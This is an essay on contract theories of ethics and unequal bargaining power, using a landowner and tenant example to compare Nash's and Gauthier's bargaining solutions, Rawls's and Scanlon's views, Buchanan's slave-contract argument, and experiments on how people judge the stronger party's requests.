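# Contract theories of ethics and the problem of unequal power

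## What is a contract theory of ethics, and where does equality enter it?

A contract theory of ethics holds that a moral principle is justified if suitably placed people would agree to it, or if none of them could reasonably reject it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* traces the idea back to Protagoras and Epicurus. Thomas Hobbes gave it its modern form in the seventeenth century, Locke, Rousseau and Kant reworked it, and the American philosopher John Rawls revived it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) after a long period out of favour. Some of these writers wanted to know when a government is legitimate and others what individuals owe one another, but much the same method works for both questions. The theorist describes a situation without agreed rules and the people in it (what they want, what they know, how they reason), then works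 out which rules they would agree on.

Most of these theorists treat the parties as equals. Actual people differ enormously in wealth, strength and need, and many owe their positions to a past wrong. Suppose that a landowner and a landless tenant can together produce a harvest worth 100. Without an agreement, the owner gets 40 and the tenant gets 0. These outcomes are called the disagreement point. Working together adds 60, so both gain from any division that gives the owner more than 40 and the tenant more than 0. Suppose also that someone seized the land from the tenant's grandparents, a fact the figures do not reflect.

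Suppose the tenant agrees to work for 5. Both parties gain, and neither used force or fraud to reach the deal. Many people will still think something is wrong, though they may disagree about whether the problem is the size of the share, the owner's power over the tenant, or the theft two generations ago.

### What an imaginary agreement can show

The tenant's signature does not settle the matter for a contract theorist, because recent theories hardly rely on actual consent. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that people are not bound by their ancestors' consent. Theorists have since turned to hypothetical agreement, but the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in 1975 that an agreement people would have made, but did not make, binds nobody. By this reasoning, the tenant is not bound just because a better-informed and more impartial version of the tenant would have signed.

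The usual answer is that the imaginary agreement is a way of finding out what reasons people have, and does not itself bind anyone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry's account, roughly, imagined choosers in a specified setting choose some rules, and their choice gives real people a reason to accept those rules to the extent that real people can share the choosers' reasons. T. M. Scanlon, whose *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) prompted a large literature, now puts even less weight on the agreement. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) somewhat regrets naming his theory "contractualism", because the name suggests that morality rests on an actual or hypothetical agreement. He bases morality on facts about the reasons individuals have to accept or reject principles.

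This meets Dworkin's objection, but it makes nearly everything depend on how the theorist describes the choosers. An imagined tenant who is as hungry as the real one will sign for very little, but she probably won't if she doesn't know that she is the tenant. Both results reflect the theorist's description of her rather than anything about agreement as such.

Contract theorists also differ over how much the imagined choice proves. On the strongest reading, a principle is just because the choosers would pick it in the right setting, so there is no independent standard for criticising their choice. On a weaker reading, the choice is only evidence about which principles people can justify to one another. Rawls sometimes leaned towards the strong reading, though the same encyclopedia entry takes the weaker one to be his considered view. The difference matters for the tenant because, if the choice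 is only evidence, her case can count against a set-up that approves her lease at 5.

### Contractarianism and contractualism

In contractarianism, the branch of contract theory that runs from Hobbes to David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986), self-interested parties bargain for mutual advantage. In contractualism, the branch that runs from Kant to Rawls and Scanlon, the parties have equal moral standing and seek principles they can justify to each other.

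Contractarians want to answer someone who asks why he should be moral at all. Since he may not care about other people, they try to show that moral rules benefit him anyway, because everyone is exposed to harm from others and everyone can gain by working with them. If the argument succeeds, it derives morality from prudence alone. But the rules then protect only people who have something to offer or can make trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* describes the worry that this leaves out severely disabled people, the global poor and animals. The tenant is protected because her work adds 60 to the harvest, but a tenant too ill to work might not be.

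A second difficulty, internal to the project, concerns the situation from which bargaining starts. If the theorist puts no constraints on it, the outcome may simply reflect what Rawls called "threat advantage", a better share won because one can make disagreement worse for the other party than for oneself. The theorist can add moral constraints to prevent this, but then some morality exists before the agreement, and it becomes unclear how much of morality the agreement explains. Contractarians have replied that fair starting conditions follow from rationality itself, or that bargains struck on unfair terms do not last. Both replies are still disputed.

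Contractualists start from the claim that persons matter equally and ask which principles fit that claim, so they do not try to persuade the sceptic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* distinguishes them from contractarians by motive. People in both kinds of theory want to justify themselves to others, but the contractarian's agent wants this because it gets others to serve his interests, while the contractualist's agent wants it for its own sake. A contractarian owner therefore has no reason to justify himself to a tenant he no longer needs.

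Sources disagree about which branch Gerald Gaus, a philosopher of public justification, belongs to. The encyclopedia's survey of contemporary theories lists him among the contractualists, while Scanlon groups him with Gauthier. On Gaus's view, a principle is justifiable only if every citizen has sufficient reason, by that citizen's own standards, to prefer it to having no principle on the matter. Scanlon objects that a single person who thinks the needy undeserving can then block any duty to help them. Gaus regards his condition as what respect for each person requires, and Scanlon asks in return about respect for the people whose need the others dismiss. This dispute matters for the landowner case because having no principle leaves the owner with 40 and the tenant with 0. To meet Gaus's condition, a rule would have to be preferable, by the owner's own standards, to a situation in which the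 owner is already fairly comfortable.

### Equality as a fact, as a condition and as a standing

Equality can enter a contract theory as a supposed fact about people. Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), argues that nature has made people so nearly equal that nobody can claim a benefit that another could not claim as well. In body, "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by secret plotting or by joining with others in the same danger. Hobbes argues, half jokingly, that people are equal in mind too, because nearly everyone is satisfied with his own share of wisdom and there is no better sign that something has been equally distributed. Because people are equal in ability, they have equal hope of getting what they want. That hope leads to mutual fear, and fear leads to war, which gives everyone a reason to seek peace. The terms of peace are also equal, since each person should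 be content with as much liberty against others as he would allow others against himself.

The tenant could presumably kill the owner in his sleep, and a village of tenants could do much more. But once a state guards the owner's title, that ability helps her much less, and the equality Hobbes relied on has shrunk. The blog post *The Social Contract Tradition by Will Kymlicka (Part 2)* (2009), which summarises an essay by the political philosopher Will Kymlicka, notes more generally that the old, the very young, the sick and the disabled may lack an equal power to harm, and that technology can narrow or widen the gap. Hobbes also had a second basis for equality, a law of nature that every man acknowledge every other as his equal. Because that law is about how to treat people, it could in principle hold even if they are not equally dangerous.

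Rawls, following Hume, made a related factual assumption when he described the circumstances of justice, the conditions under which rules of justice are both possible and necessary. Goods must be moderately scarce, people must pursue their own interests, and each must be able to gain from cooperating with the rest. This assumption is weaker than equal strength, and the owner and the tenant easily satisfy it, but it still requires each party to be of some use to the others. Hume accepted the implication that we would owe no duties of justice to creatures too weak to make us feel their resentment.

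Rawls instead puts equality in the conditions of the choice. Because people are unequal in strength and fortune, he imagines an original position, a meeting at which the parties choose principles of justice behind a veil of ignorance, that is, without knowing their own place, talents or aims. Nobody can use land ownership to hold out for better terms, because nobody knows who owns land. Rawls had rejected bargaining solutions as early as 1958, remarking that "to each according to his threat advantage" is hardly a principle of fairness. His theory has an advantage over Hobbes's in that it would not be refuted if the strong turned out to be much stronger than the weak. But he needs a reason for imposing these conditions, and the one he gives is moral. He is looking for arrangements acceptable to "free persons who have no authority over one another".

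For Scanlon, equality lies in each person's standing to demand a justification from the others. He uses no veil of ignorance, so the tenant knows that she is the tenant and the owner knows what he owns. An act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Scanlon calls such justification "interactive" because whether one person's objection succeeds depends on how it compares with the objections of people in other positions. He also complains that people usually judge whether a moral theory is too demanding by looking at what agents must give up, which directs attention to those well enough placed to make sacrifices. One should also ask whether the people who would have benefited have sufficient reason to accept their fate if nobody makes the sacrifice. In the landowner case, that means asking whether the tenant can accept 5 as well as whether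 the owner can be expected to give up 95.

A starting point is strictly egalitarian if no party's greater strength, wealth or better alternatives can affect which principles are justified, and each party's reasons count on the same terms. Rawls and Scanlon both aim for this. Hobbes does not quite, because in his theory equal terms depend largely on people being roughly equally dangerous to one another. Neither does Gauthier, who lets the parties bargain knowing what they own. The opposite is an asymmetry-based starting point, where the theorist begins with relations of dependence, vulnerability or domination and asks what is owed within them.

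Even a strictly egalitarian starting point leaves open what the parties are to share. *On the Scope of Egalitarian Justice* asks whether the social contract only adds equal gains from cooperation to the unequal gains people can make by themselves, or must also compensate for their initial inequality in natural endowments. Most egalitarians think it must compensate, but Gauthier rejects the idea. A similar question arises over land. Sharing only the 60 that cooperation adds gives the owner 70 and the tenant 30, while sharing the whole harvest equally gives each of them 50. Both divisions are equal in some respect, and the difference of 20 for each party depends entirely on whether the owner is entitled to keep his 40 before the sharing begins.

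### Kinds of power

Power in the most general sense need not involve anyone else. Hobbes defines a man's power as his "present means to obtain some future apparent good", and he counts riches, reputation and friends as power, along with strength and prudence. He adds that power tends to grow, because each acquisition is a means to the next. Power over others is the narrower ability to affect what another person does or what happens to her.

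In *Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power*, the psychologists Le Pargneux and Cushman draw more exact definitions from research on negotiation. Bargaining power is the ability to get another person to agree to one's own terms. Richard Emerson, a sociologist of power, held in 1962 that the power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A. B's dependence rises with the value B places on what is at stake, and falls as B finds the same or better things elsewhere. The tenant needs the harvest to live and has no other source, so she is highly dependent. The owner would like a share of the extra 60 but can live on 40. If a second landowner offered her 30, her bargaining power would rise, even though the first owner's land and its history had not changed.

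A person is dominated if another has the power to interfere in her life at will, whether or not he uses it. If the owner gives the tenant 50 every year out of kindness but may evict her whenever he likes, she has a good share but is still dominated. If the law instead fixes the rent and forbids eviction, she depends on the field as much as before, since she has nowhere else to go, but the owner no longer has that power over her. Emerson's equation helps predict who gets the better deal, but it doesn't cover domination, because it measures need and leaves out what the other party may do unchecked.

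Contract theorists have usually said more about force than about need. Their standard first rule is that nobody may obtain agreement by force or fraud. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on contractarianism acknowledges that there is a fine line between coercing someone with violence and using the threat of poverty to persuade her to accept bad terms. Hobbes saw nothing odd in gaining from another person's need. In a contract, he writes, I merit what I receive "by vertue of my own power, and the Contractors need", which fairly describes the lease at 5.

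### Describing, condemning and repairing

To account for unequal power, a theory should do at least three things, though it may do one without the others. It should help us describe unequal power, including who has it, where it comes from and how it affects what people accept. It should give grounds for condemning unequal power where it is wrong. And it should guide repair by setting out what those who hold power, or who have gained from its past use, ought to do now.

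Contractarians seem well equipped to describe the bargain. The figures 40 and 0 explain much of why the tenant takes a poor offer. Carole Pateman and Charles Mills, two critics of the tradition, describe more than the bargain. Their model is a domination contract, which treats existing society as an agreement among the powerful to subordinate others. They use it to explain and condemn male and white supremacy rather than to justify anything. Condemnation needs a standard by which terms can be wrong even though someone accepted them. By such a standard, the tenant may have more than one complaint. Her share could be unfair. The owner's power to evict her could be wrong even if her share were generous. The seizure of the land wronged her grandparents, whatever anyone does with it today.

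Repair is harder because it requires a view about the baseline against which to measure gains and losses. A lease that gives the tenant 30 is a large gain for her compared with the present baseline of 40 and 0, but it may well be a loss compared with a baseline in which her family had kept the land. Although Gauthier relies on bargaining, he requires that the parties reached their starting positions without coercion and that no one bettered himself by worsening others. On its face, that rules out the owner's 40, or at least the part he owes to the seizure. It is less obvious how the requirement applies if the present owner bought the land in good faith from the heirs of whoever took it, and a rule for dividing the next harvest would not settle that question.

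## What do unequal parties agree to when they bargain?

If economists know what the owner and the tenant would each get without a deal, they can calculate how the two would divide the harvest. They call these no-deal payoffs the disagreement point, and a bargaining problem consists of that point and the set of outcomes the parties can reach together. Here the disagreement point is 40 for the owner and 0 for the tenant, and the outcomes are all the ways of dividing 100. Mutual advantage alone leaves a wide range of divisions open, because both parties gain whether the lease gives the tenant 5 or 55. Anyone who wants to derive moral principles from a bargain needs a reason to pick one division out of that range.

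### Nash's solution

The best-known answer is in *The Bargaining Problem*, by the mathematician John Nash (1950). Nash imagined two highly rational people who know each other's preferences and are equally good at bargaining. He concluded that they would choose the outcome with the largest product of gains, where a person's gain is what she gets minus what she would have got without an agreement. If the owner takes x, the product is (x − 40) × (100 − x), which is largest when x is 70. Each party then gains 30, and the product is 900. If the lease leaves the tenant with 5, the owner gains 55, the tenant gains 5, and the product is only 275.

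Nash did not choose the product because it looked fair. He set out conditions, or axioms, that a solution ought to satisfy, and proved that no other rule satisfies all of them:

- Efficiency: the parties do not settle for an outcome if another one would be better for both.
- Symmetry: parties whose bargaining positions are identical gain equally.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the parties would pick an outcome from a wide range, they would still pick it from a narrower range that includes it.
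- Scale invariance: the units in which we measure one person's satisfaction make no difference. (Nash built this into his account of satisfaction and did not list it separately.)

Efficiency and symmetry are enough to settle the landowner case. There is 60 to gain, and either party could gain all of it, so their positions are identical once we count only gains. By symmetry they gain equally, and by efficiency they divide the full 60. The other two axioms matter in lopsided cases, such as Nash's own example of Bill and Jack, who swap small possessions without using money. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. He gains 12 units of satisfaction and Jack gains 5. The product of their gains is 60, and no other swap has a higher product. Each man's units are arbitrary, so these numbers don't show that Bill did better. If we doubled all of Jack's numbers, they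 would make the same swap.

The theory measures satisfaction, not money, so the division of 70 to 30 assumes that satisfaction rises evenly with money for both parties, which is doubtful for someone close to hunger. Suppose the tenant's satisfaction rises with the square root of her share, so that the first few units matter far more to her than later ones, while the owner's still rises evenly. The product is then largest when the owner gets 80 and the tenant 20. She would rather have a small share for certain than gamble on a larger one, and under Nash's rule this caution reduces her share by 10. Her terms are worse only because of her need, since nobody has threatened her and she would still get 0 without a deal.

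### The same rule with different starting points

If we again treat money as satisfaction, Nash's solution gives the owner half the harvest, plus half the difference between what he and the tenant would each get without an agreement. In the original case, that is 50 plus 20, or 70. The table shows what happens when the starting point changes.

| Situation | Without agreement (owner, tenant) | Division (owner, tenant) |
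|---|---|---|
| The original case | 40, 0 | 70, 30 |
| The owner can burn down the tenant's house | 40, −20 | 80, 20 |
| The same threat, but carrying it out would cost the owner 10 | 30, −20 | 75, 25 |
| The tenant can burn down the owner's barn | 10, 0 | 55, 45 |
| A court reverses the seizure, and each can grow 20 alone | 20, 20 | 50, 50 |
| The original case, with a bargaining weight of 0.75 for the owner | 40, 0 | 85, 15 |

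The owner can collect the extra 10 without burning anything, as long as the tenant believes he would. By the formula, any threat benefits the person making it if carrying it out would hurt the other party more. The owner's threat therefore helps him even if he would lose 10 by carrying it out, because the tenant would lose 20. The tenant can make the same kind of threat if she can get near the barn. Nash left such cases out of his 1950 paper by assuming that neither party could affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. He took up threats in a second paper three years later.

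The last row drops the symmetry axiom, as later theorists did, so that one party's gain can count for more in the product. Here the owner's gain is raised to the power 0.75 and the tenant's to the power 0.25. The owner takes three quarters of the 60, which is 45 on top of his 40. His larger weight can stand for greater patience, a tougher manner or the right to make the first offer.

In every other row, the rule treats the owner and the tenant alike, because they would exchange shares if they exchanged places. A rule can therefore treat the parties symmetrically and still produce a division that reflects their unequal power. Nash said that his symmetry axiom expresses equality of bargaining skill, but a tenant who bargains as shrewdly as her landlord still gets only 30. If she is too ill to add anything to the harvest, there is no gain to share and she gets nothing. Psychologists have studied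 by experiment what people think of such divisions.

### Gauthier's rule

Nash was predicting what rational people could expect from a bargain, while Gauthier wanted to derive morality from one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the parties in a theory like Gauthier's cannot rely on moral judgements.

Gauthier called his rule minimax relative concession. Each party first claims as much as it could get without leaving the other worse off than no deal would. The owner claims 100 and the tenant claims 60. Both then have to give something up. A party's relative concession is the amount it gives up divided by the whole gain it claimed. The parties choose the division that makes the larger of the two fractions as small as possible. If the owner gets 70 and the tenant gets 30, each has given up 30 of a possible gain of 60, so both fractions are one half. Under the lease that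 gives the tenant 5, the owner has conceded one twelfth and the tenant eleven twelfths.

Gauthier's rule is a variant of one by Kalai and Smorodinsky, whose *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975) proved that a different set of four axioms also yields a unique solution. Gauthier's rule and Nash's give the same answer in the simple landowner case but not in general. Suppose custom forbids a tenant to receive more than 40. Under Nash's rule the division stays at 70 to 30, because that division is still available. Under Gauthier's, the tenant's opening claim falls from 60 to 40, and the division becomes 76 to 24. She loses 6 because of a limit she would not have reached anyway. *The Maximum Claims of Gauthier's Bargainers* (2010) examines whether the fixed social inequalities in Gauthier's theory are acceptable, which seems a fair worry if custom can lower what a tenant may ask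 for. Gauthier later gave up his own rule in favour of Nash's.

Under either rule, the parties divide only what their cooperation adds. For this reason, Hardin (2009), in *Bargaining for Justice*, calls Gauthier's theory a partial theory of distributive justice. The owner's initial 40 is not divided, so letting him keep it requires a separate argument.

### The proviso

Gauthier required that no one enter the bargain with an advantage gained by worsening another person's position, unless he could not otherwise avoid worsening his own. He rejected starting either from the worst that each party could do to the other or from wherever people end up after struggling without rules. He adapted his requirement, the proviso, from John Locke's condition that a person who takes land must leave "enough, and as good" for others. To decide whether the owner has worsened the tenant's position, Gauthier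 compares it with how she would have fared in his absence.

The proviso rules out the threat to burn the house. Nobody would burn it in the owner's absence, so the owner may not bargain from −20, and the division returns from 80–20 to 70–30. It is harder to explain why a self-interested owner should accept this restriction. Gauthier answers that people who agree to terms based on predation encourage more of it. A rational person will therefore be disposed to keep only agreements that are close to fair, which he calls narrow compliance. If enough people have this disposition, predators gain nothing. Critics found a fault in his definition of narrow compliance, and Koons (1994) proposes a friendly amendment to fix it.

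Even with a sound definition, I doubt that this argument works for the tenant.

She gets 5 if she signs and 0 if she refuses. Refusing helps her only if it makes the owner raise his offer, and he can live on 40 while he waits. Narrow compliance is sensible for people who can hold out. If the proviso is also to protect people who cannot, it seems to need a moral basis, and then the bargain no longer explains all of morality. Koons criticises Gauthier's defence of a Lockean baseline on different grounds. He treats the definition of fairness as a coordination problem, in which people mainly need to settle on the same answer. If several baselines would do, rationality alone may not require the parties to start from Locke's.

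The proviso clearly covers a man who has just seized the field. He bettered himself by worsening the family's position, so he cannot use 40 and 0 as the starting point for bargaining. If the fair starting point is 20 each, the division becomes 50 to 50. An owner who bought the field in good faith is a harder case. His own conduct has worsened nobody's position, but he may still fail the test of absence, because without him the tenant could work the field herself and grow 20. The same would be true if his ancestors had cleared empty land, so the test does not distinguish stolen fields from those acquired fairly. Gauthier also lets people enclose land if others end up no worse off. A lease at 30 might meet that condition, since 30 is more than the tenant could grow alone, and it would then be acceptable without any inquiry into the seizure.

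If the tenant's family worked for 5 a year over forty years, when a fair start would have brought them 50 a year, they lost 1,800, or eighteen harvests. Correcting the starting point improves the tenant's share of the next harvest but leaves open who owes her family the 1,800.

### A contract between master and slave

The economist James Buchanan described a bargain without a proviso in *Constitutional Contract*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975). He tried to explain how law could arise among self-interested people without presuming that they were equal. He imagined two people on an island who have no rights at all. Each divides his effort between producing goods, guarding them and stealing from the other, until neither can do better by changing his own behaviour. Buchanan called the result the natural distribution, and treated it as the only position from which people can begin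 to contract. Since guarding and stealing waste effort, both gain by agreeing to disarm.

If one party is much stronger, he may prefer to let the other work and then seize the product. Buchanan accepted that the disarmament agreement may then resemble a slave contract, in which the weak produce for the strong in return for something above bare subsistence. Suppose a captive produces 50, and his captor seizes 45 but spends 20 on guards. Without an agreement, the captor has 25 and the captive has 5. If the captive promises not to resist, they save the 20 and, by Nash's rule, split it equally, so the captor gets 35 and the captive 15. Under Gauthier's proviso, the captive would start from the 50 he could have had without the captor. The captor would then have nothing to offer him, so there would be no contract.

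Gauthier objected to Buchanan that slaves would walk away if their masters removed the chains and dismissed the guards. In *Exchanges with and without the sword*, Meadowcroft (2023) describes Buchanan's reply that the coercion occurred in the anarchy before the contract. Buchanan held that we can call an agreement coercive only by comparison with a feasible alternative, and that the slave has none: "If a slave cannot survive independently, can he be said to be coerced?" But the slave may lack an alternative because the master captured him. By Buchanan's reasoning, a master could make an agreement less coercive by destroying more of the slave's options.

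Buchanan called slavery self-evidently unfair and meant his theory to explain how such institutions could arise, not to defend them. But he also wanted everyone whose rights are affected by a change in the rules to agree to it. Meadowcroft argues that this gives slaveowners a veto over abolition, although Buchanan never discussed the case. Reformers could buy the owners' consent, much as the British government compensated slaveowners when it abolished slavery in its territories in 1833. Meadowcroft thinks such a payment might be the least bad course if it prevents a war, but it rewards the wrongdoers. In the landowner case, the tenant would have to pay the owner to give back her grandparents' field.

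Meadowcroft proposes a right of exit, which he thinks Buchanan could have accepted because Buchanan himself saw human beings as able to choose what they become. This right would rule out the slave contract, but it helps the tenant less, since she is already free to leave with 0. Gauthier's test is also less clear in her case. If the guards went home, the slave would leave, whereas the tenant would stay and plough the field for herself. Whether that makes her lease coercive depends on whether the owner has a good title, which a right of exit does not settle.

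### Rawls's complaint about threat advantage

Rawls objected to the whole approach. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes a passage from Rawls's *Justice as Fairness* (2001) that extends the old complaint about threat advantage to political power, wealth and native endowments. Rawls adds that advantages some people happen to have gained through history should not affect their agreement on principles for society's basic institutions. This applies to the seizure as well as the threat to burn the house. He also measures mutual advantage from equal division rather than from people's present situation in an unjust society.

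A contractarian can answer that Rawls has stated a conviction without arguing for it. People often accept the influence of bargaining power in wage negotiations and commercial contracts. If moral rules are supposed to benefit everyone, they may have to reflect what the strong could get without them, or the strong will have no reason to comply.

The answer is weaker in the landowner case than it first appears, because an equal division still gives the owner 50, which is 10 more than he would get alone. He can complain only that he would gain more at 70. If he could get 60 without the tenant, equal division would leave him worse off than no deal, and the two views would really conflict. Rawls would still call his advantage irrelevant to justice, while a contractarian would have to let him keep it unless the proviso took it away.

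### Is symmetry part of rationality?

Contractarians who reject Rawls's benchmark still rely on a form of equality, because without the symmetry axiom nothing rules out the division of 85 to 15. Gauthier defends the axiom by arguing that no rational person will concede more than he would expect an equally rational person to concede in the same position. If he is right, the equal division of gains needs no moral premise.

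The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a dispute on this point between John Thrasher and Johanna Thoma. Thrasher argued in 2014 that symmetry is a substantive constraint that does not follow from rationality. He thinks this fatally undermines Gauthier's theory and those built on Nash's solution, which were meant to show that rules of justice follow from rational bargaining. A simple game supports him. The owner and the tenant each write down a demand, and both get what they asked for if the demands add up to no more than 100. Otherwise the owner gets 40 and the tenant gets 0. If the tenant expects the owner to demand 95, her best demand is 5, and if he expects her to demand 5, his best demand is 95. The same holds for 70 and 30 and for every other pair that adds up to 100 and leaves both better off than no deal. Two perfectly rational people could settle on any of these pairs, and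 their history may determine which one they expect.

Thoma replied in 2015 that such worries can be met once we correctly understand the question contractarians are asking, and she derived symmetry without moral premises. But she describes only what the parties must believe when they agree, not how they come to believe it, and she does not claim to show that their beliefs can converge on only one division. Some of Thrasher's problem therefore remains, since the demand game is difficult because expectations could settle on so many divisions.

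For the tenant, the dispute is over whether she gets 15 or 30. If Thrasher is right, a contractarian cannot exclude a bargaining weight that favours the owner, so she may get only 15. If Thoma is right, that weight is excluded and she gets 30. She does not get 50 in either case, because symmetry only requires that both parties gain equally over what they would have without a deal, which is 0 for her and 40 for the owner.

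### Choosing disagreement points as rights

In *Justice as Optimific Bargaining*, Studtmann (2025) proposes that the parties also choose the starting point. He keeps Nash's framework and tries to answer two of Rawls's objections, that threats affect the outcome and that there are too many possible solutions. The parties select "maximal disagreement points" and treat them as rights, which equalises their bargaining power. Studtmann then derives a rule for dividing the surplus, the Kantian solution, which satisfies symmetry and four other axioms of fairness. The parties cannot always achieve this solution, so he offers it as an ideal that Nash's solution can approximate.

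In the landowner case, such a right might guarantee the tenant an income whether or not she signs. Only 40 is available without cooperation, so the highest equal guarantee is 20 each, and the division would again be 50 to 50. The owner would get 20 less than in the original bargain, so he would have no self-interested reason to agree.

Studtmann's parties agree because they follow a moral rule, Pure Strategy Deontarianism, which he describes as a synthesis of Kantian deontology (an ethics of duty) and utilitarian altruism (concern for everyone's welfare). Their equal bargaining power therefore comes from a moral commitment they hold before they bargain. A contractualist can accept this, because contractualism already starts from equal moral standing. But a contractarian would still have to explain why the owner should adopt the rule. Someone would also have to enforce the tenant's right,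 since a guarantee of 20 would help her little if the owner could keep her off the land.

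## Do people think it fair for the stronger party to get more?

Rawls denied that a stronger bargaining position has anything to do with fairness, but several psychologists now argue that ordinary moral judgement works much as Nash's rule does. If they are right, even people who know no bargaining theory find it more acceptable for the stronger party to get the better terms.

### Moral judgement as a substitute for negotiation

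Levine, Chater and colleagues, in *Resource-rational contractualism*, start from a problem that every group of people faces. Their aims conflict and each person's success depends on what the others do, but they can often achieve more together than alone. The ideal solution might be for everyone to negotiate, but people rarely have the time or the information. Levine and colleagues propose that people instead use mental shortcuts that come close to the result of a negotiation with much less effort. "Resource-rational" refers to this trade-off between the effort of finding a good agreement and the benefit of having one.

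People can save effort by settling on a standard they can reuse. If everyone in a village accepts that tenants keep a third of the crop, nobody has to negotiate at harvest time. People can also imagine a negotiation instead of holding one, which psychologists call virtual bargaining. Le Pargneux (2025), in *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, sums it up in a question: "What would we agree to do, if we could negotiate?" Levine and colleagues think that weighing up benefits and following rules against certain acts, both common in moral thought, are partly shortcuts of this sort. They also explain changes in moral rules as renegotiations, which people begin when circumstances change or someone finds a better arrangement. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to AI systems.

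People would not always agree to what does the most good overall. Suppose two people must divide 10 tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. The total is largest, at $20, if the second person gets everything, but the first would never agree to that. Nash's rule gives them 5 tokens each, for a total of $15. Levine and colleagues expect most people to find this split fairer.

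The same reasoning predicts that people who judge fairness by imagining a negotiation will think it fair for someone who would go hungry without a deal to get less than someone who would barely notice the loss. In the landowner case, someone reasoning this way would settle on about 70 for the owner and 30 for the tenant. They would still object to the lease at 5, because two equally skilled bargainers would not agree to it.

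All this depends on imagining the parties as they are, with the alternatives they actually have. Psychologists use "contractualism" for all contract theories, including Hobbesian ones, but a theory that ties fair shares to bargaining power is closer to contractarianism.

### The wedding ring and the cheap watch

Frank has dropped his wedding ring down a well, and Sam has dropped a cheap watch down the same well. One of them has to climb down and get muddy while the other holds the rope. Both gain if somebody goes, but Frank loses far more if nobody does, so Sam has more bargaining power.

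Le Pargneux and Cushman asked people how morally appropriate it would be for Sam to ask Frank to go down. The scale ran from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 100 (extremely appropriate), with 50 meaning neither. Other participants rated the same request from Frank to Sam. Sam's request averaged 62, and Frank's averaged 39.

In another story, Michael and David are in a canoe that will tip over unless one of them jumps into the cold water. The canoe holds Michael's very expensive camera equipment and David's lunch. Participants rated David's request that Michael jump at 56, and Michael's request that David jump at 42.

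Le Pargneux and Cushman ran five experiments with 12 such stories. They recruited 3,025 people in the United States through an online platform and excluded those who failed an attention check, which left 2,802. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, so they could not pick a favourable analysis after seeing the data. The table gives average ratings for four of the experiments. The effect size, d, is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

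| Experiment | What participants judged | Stronger party | Weaker party | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asking the other to do the unpleasant task | 60.3 | 42.1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Refusing to do it, so that the other does it | 53.2 | 32.2 | 0.81 |
| 4 | Refusing, on five measures of moral judgement | 46.4 | 31.4 | 0.73 |
| 5a | Asking, when the parties differ in their alternatives | 54.5 | 51.9 | 0.13 |
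| 5b | Refusing, when the parties differ in their alternatives | 40.9 | 31.9 | 0.44 |

The effect varied considerably between stories. It was largest in a story where one of two colleagues had to rush to the airport to save a business deal that would earn only one of them a $100,000 bonus. The colleague with no bonus at stake scored 69 for refusing to go, and the one with the bonus scored 21. The effect was much smaller in a story where two painters had left their work out in the rain, even though one had spent months on his painting and the other half an hour.

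In the fourth experiment, participants also rated how wrong and how blameworthy the refusal was, and whether the person who refused seemed morally good or bad. They judged the weaker party more harshly on every measure, including his character (34, against 47 for the stronger party). A person in a weak position may therefore have to choose between doing the unpleasant work and losing others' good opinion.

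The third experiment tested whether the size of the gap matters. The weaker party always refused, and only the amount he stood to lose varied. Frank had dropped a bracelet, a gold chain or his wedding ring, and the colleague's bonus was $1,000, $10,000 or $100,000. Standard bargaining theories predict worse terms for someone with more to lose, so Le Pargneux and Cushman expected harsher ratings too. Ratings fell from 32.8 when the weaker party had least to lose to 31.3 when he had most, a difference that was statistically significant (p = .024) but negligible in size (d = 0.06).

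People seem to notice who is weaker and largely ignore by how much, roughly as one would expect if they were using a shortcut that takes little effort. The design may also have contributed, because Frank and Sam cannot split the climb, so people could not respond to a wider gap by adjusting each man's share. Even the mildest versions left one party with clearly more to lose, so the experiment does not show how small a gap has to be before people treat the parties as equals.

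### Leeway without entitlement

Participants condemned the stronger party less than they condemned the weaker party for refusing to do the task, but the ratings give little sign that they thought his strength entitled him to refuse. His average ratings when he refused ranged from 41 to 53, on a scale where 50 is neutral.

Participants may also have been thinking about who benefits rather than who has power. Frank benefits most if somebody goes down the well, and they may have thought that whoever benefits most should make the most effort. Le Pargneux and Cushman find it plausible that many participants reasoned this way, and they regard the rule as a shortcut to the result of a negotiation. But they concede that a theorist like Scanlon could accept a principle that people should act when they have more at stake, because it may be that nobody could reasonably reject it. The results would then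 fit contractualism about as well as they fit a bargaining theory.

The fifth experiment, in which the parties have different alternatives to a deal, does not distinguish between these explanations. In one story, Brian and George both want to close a deal, and one of them must give up a day to travel to the other's office. Brian could make a similar deal with someone else, but George's company would be at risk if this one fell through. George therefore has less bargaining power, but he also gains more from the deal.

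A third explanation is that participants were trying to maximise total welfare. Le Pargneux and Cushman consider this unlikely, partly because participants would have to make rather elaborate assumptions about how much satisfaction each party gets. This explanation also does not easily fit earlier experiments with economic games, in which people thought a player deserved more simply because the rules gave that player a stronger role.

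They also say that their findings are hard to reconcile with Gauthier's theory, because his bargainers start from a position in which they cannot exploit their power. This claim seems too strong, because Gauthier's proviso removes only advantages that a party gained by worsening someone else's position, and Sam did nothing to make Frank drop his ring. The findings fit Gauthier's theory better than that of Rawls, whose parties would not know which of them had lost the ring.

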